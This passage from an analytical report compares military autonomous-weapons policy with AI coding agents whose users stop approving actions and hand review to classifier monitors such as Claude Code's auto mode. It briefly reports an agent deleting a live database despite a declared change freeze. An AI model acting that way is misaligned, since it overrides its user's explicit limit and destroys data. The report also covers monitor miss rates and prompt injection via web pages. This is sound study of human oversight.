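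The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires tests of AI in weapons but leaves the methods to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the directive's limits in reporting that it does not cover the use or testing of AI.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to relax than its own directive, but a panel's approval does not make the rules law.

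On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of uncrewed systems. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers.

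None of this changes who must approve an autonomous weapon, but it does create a powerful buyer for such weapons. The working group on the directive has no comparable backing. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has also issued guidance to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons could use the defensive exemptions, so autonomy may spread fastest among them.

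The United States and China also discussed human control when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account of the talks, according to which the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even a written agreement might have changed little, because a person who switches Patriot to automatic mode is "involved" in what it then shoots down.

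### The case that the directive slows the drift

The directive makes it harder to drift into some increases in autonomy. Before the military can field a weapon that selects its own targets for attack, three senior officials must consider what its operators will be able to do and take responsibility for the particular design. This requirement comes close to what distinguishes a planned increase from drift. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision added a flowchart and the working group, which turned a vague process into one that officials could carry out.

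But a usable procedure can also help weapons get approved. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in the revision, and *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, warns that it could make development easier instead of controlling it. The critics' best evidence is the list of exemptions, which grew between the two versions. The rule is better at controlling weapons that cross a clear line than systems in which people keep their formal role but do less of the work.

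Making people responsible doesn't solve that problem by itself. *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by ICRAC, a group of scholars who oppose such weapons, notes that commanders and operators are responsible for obeying the law of war. An operator who could not realistically have stopped an attack might then be blamed for it, as Hawley thought had happened after the F/A-18 shootdown.

### The case against a stricter rule

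Requiring a person to approve every target would close most of these gaps, but opponents argue that it would lead to more deaths. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused were due to misidentified targets. People made most of those mistakes, and better software might have prevented some.

This is a good argument for software that helps to identify targets, but a weaker one for software that selects them. A computer could warn a pilot that a supposed military lorry looks like a school bus and still leave the decision to the pilot. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a Ranger platoon's 2009 firefight in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment, so knowing that soldiers make terrible mistakes does not settle the matter. A strict rule would do the most harm when nobody has time to approve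 each shot, as in a large missile attack, so it would probably need an exemption for defence.

Opponents also fear losing to a country with fewer scruples. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports the argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The war in Ukraine gives this argument only limited support, because pilots there still controlled most drones despite the jamming. The argument could be stronger in a future war with longer distances and fewer pilots.

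The deputy secretary can already waive the senior review when the need is urgent, which would cover such a war. A stricter rule could include the same waiver. But a weapon approved in an emergency could stay in use afterwards, as Patriot's automatic mode did after 1991, and the 2023 text sets no date on which a waiver expires.

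## AI coding agents: users who stop approving each action

Many users of AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, have stopped approving each action. In 2026 the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automatic checks that approve actions in the user's place. Jamming, missile attacks and wartime urgency explain much of the autonomy in the military cases, so this civilian case helps test whether autonomy also creeps upward where there is no enemy.

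### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that read and edit files, run commands and use the internet. If a user asks it to fix a fault in a booking website, it might search the code for the cause, change two files, run the tests, read the error message and try again. It can take dozens of actions without further instructions, which makes the user's job a form of supervisory control.

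According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. These permission prompts put the user in the loop. But users could move onto the loop by telling the agent to stop asking about a kind of command, or by switching the prompts off.

An approval prompt may not contain enough information for the user to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the reported incidents. In 80 of these the user had let actions run automatically, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some involved both.

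Confining an agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, lets it ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. However, much useful work requires access outside the sandbox.

### How supervision changes with experience

The most detailed usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). For the comparison below, the paper used Claude Code sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

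| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. Someone who approves each action can object at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent during a turn. Experienced users may also have learned when the agent is likely to go wrong.

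Anthropic acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. New users start with approval prompts switched on, so part of the change may be people choosing the setting they prefer. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start.

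In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About two thirds said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only a third because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruptions are therefore good evidence that users still steer the work, but weaker evidence that they would prevent a harmful action. A user has several minutes to notice an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

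*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted about 4.5 per cent of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. After about 46 per cent of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20 to over 50 per cent. These users delegated more without becoming passive. But most of their objections came after the agent had finished, when they could still reject bad code but could not stop a harmful action it had already taken.

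Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. In the open-source sessions, however, it asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

### What users notice and miss

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. The share was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of a security incident, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. Developers who gave agents the most autonomy also tended to check the remaining approval requests least.

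For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Just under half of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

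Experiments can test what people miss without relying on self-reports. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers tasks in which an agent sometimes produced faulty code that passed the basic tests. The programmers left 43 of the 71 faults unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they were confident the code met the requirements. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

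A visible failure made the programmers more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of these seven. A second group was asked about only the ten actions that a model had picked out, including all seven, but was no more careful and allowed 46 per cent of the seven.

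A third group set standing rules in advance and did even worse, partly because they mostly chose "ask me" and then said yes. All three groups felt about equally in control. But some of the extra actions were harmless, and participants may have welcomed them. Most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example, and excluding it lowers the first group's figure to 32 per cent.

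### A second computer in place of the user

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews riskier actions before they run. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing inside the project need no review. A fast filter checks all other actions, and the classifier looks more carefully at those the filter flags. It considers what the action would do and whether the user's instructions cover it. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop the agent from deleting copies of the code on a shared server, because the user may have meant only those on their own machine. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval returns.

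Anthropic offered auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans less than five months later, on 14 August. In October the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI added a similar optional mode to its agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode than in manual mode.

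Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the new default partly by noting that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure proves little alone, since careful users would also approve nearly every command if nearly all were safe. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. This is more telling, because they evidently still used judgement when the question was worth their attention.

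The company also tested the two methods directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The published totals imply these results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands, while auto mode caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That decline would matter in ordinary use, because Anthropic reports that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

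These results probably exaggerate the difference. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that employees had refused or someone had later flagged, the classifier missed 17 per cent. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backward for people who carefully approved every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

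Auto mode did not increase the agent's autonomy for every user. About a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks bypassed, and many users had written rules that allowed almost any command. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of those rules. If a user had bypassed every check, switching to auto mode restores some control over the agent, although a computer exercises it. The switch removes a human decision if the user had been reading each prompt.

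### Complacency and machine speed

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) examines AI that writes, defends and attacks software. Ghanem argues that two forces together push people from in the loop to on the loop and then out of it. The paper describes a path on which "each step looks like a modest extension of the last", which is close to the definition of autonomy creep.

Complacency and machine speed both push users to stop approving each action. If a computer can repair a security flaw in seconds, waiting for a person takes up most of the time, and the organisation will come to see the approval step as a bottleneck. The two pressures reinforce each other because the delay is harder to justify when complacency has made the approval less useful. Once a person is approving almost everything without reading it, removing the approval step appears to save time without reducing safety.

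Anthropic made much the same case for auto mode. It argued that people were clicking through prompts by reflex, and reported that business customers using auto mode completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. This is good evidence for the move from in the loop to on the loop, although the most productive teams may have adopted the mode first.

The evidence that users are moving from on the loop to out of the loop is more mixed. Experienced users interrupted agents more often than less experienced users did. But the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight without anyone needing to watch them, and engineers review the finished changes in the morning and decide whether to use them.

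Delay also does less harm in most software work. A Patriot crew that waits may die, and a network under attack may lose data within seconds, but a developer who takes five minutes to answer a prompt usually loses only that time. In ordinary coding, saving time is a reason to want automatic approval, but the need for speed seldom makes it necessary.

Ghanem would have an accountable person set limits in advance and let the machine act at full speed within them if its actions were reversible. People would still decide what the software should do, answer for the outcome and be able to stop the process. Ghanem does not recommend that they approve every action, since this would encourage more complacency.

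### How this differs from flying an aircraft

A Claude Code user can change the permission mode mid-session by pressing two keys. Returning the Reaper fleet to hand-flown landings would be far harder. If difficulty is what keeps people from returning to manual control elsewhere, users of coding agents should do so often. Anthropic did not report in its study how often users switched back to manual approval. Switching back would restore the prompts but not necessarily users' attention to them, as the testers' decline after 50 prompts suggests.

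Mistakes are also easier to undo. Developers keep earlier versions of their code, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its general programming interface were irreversible. Still, that is one action in 125, and a busy agent may take hundreds. In 2025 an agent on another company's platform deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data was restored from a snapshot. Ghanem points out that the ability to restore the data mattered more than the instruction to the agent.

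Of Singer's three reasons for making exceptions, only the limit on one person's attention applies strongly to coding agents. No enemy jams the link between developer and agent, and if the connection fails, the agent can usually stop and wait, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Lack of time to respond is therefore usually a weak reason. Attackers can plant malicious instructions in web pages that the agent reads, but this calls for more human checking, so it does not push toward autonomy as jamming does. In coding, the limit on attention was enough to lead many users to stop approving each action, so the pattern does not depend on war.

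The decisions are also spread among far more people, since each developer can decide to stop approving commands, whereas no Air Force pilot chose alone to automate the Reaper's landings. Anthropic observed what these users were doing and then changed the default with a week's notice. The individual choices look like drift, but the new default was a planned step that the company had tested and that no outside official had to approve.

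Easy reversal may encourage users to give agents more autonomy. Four fifths of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or an easy way to undo those actions. These features make each mistake less harmful and give users a sensible reason to approve fewer actions individually.
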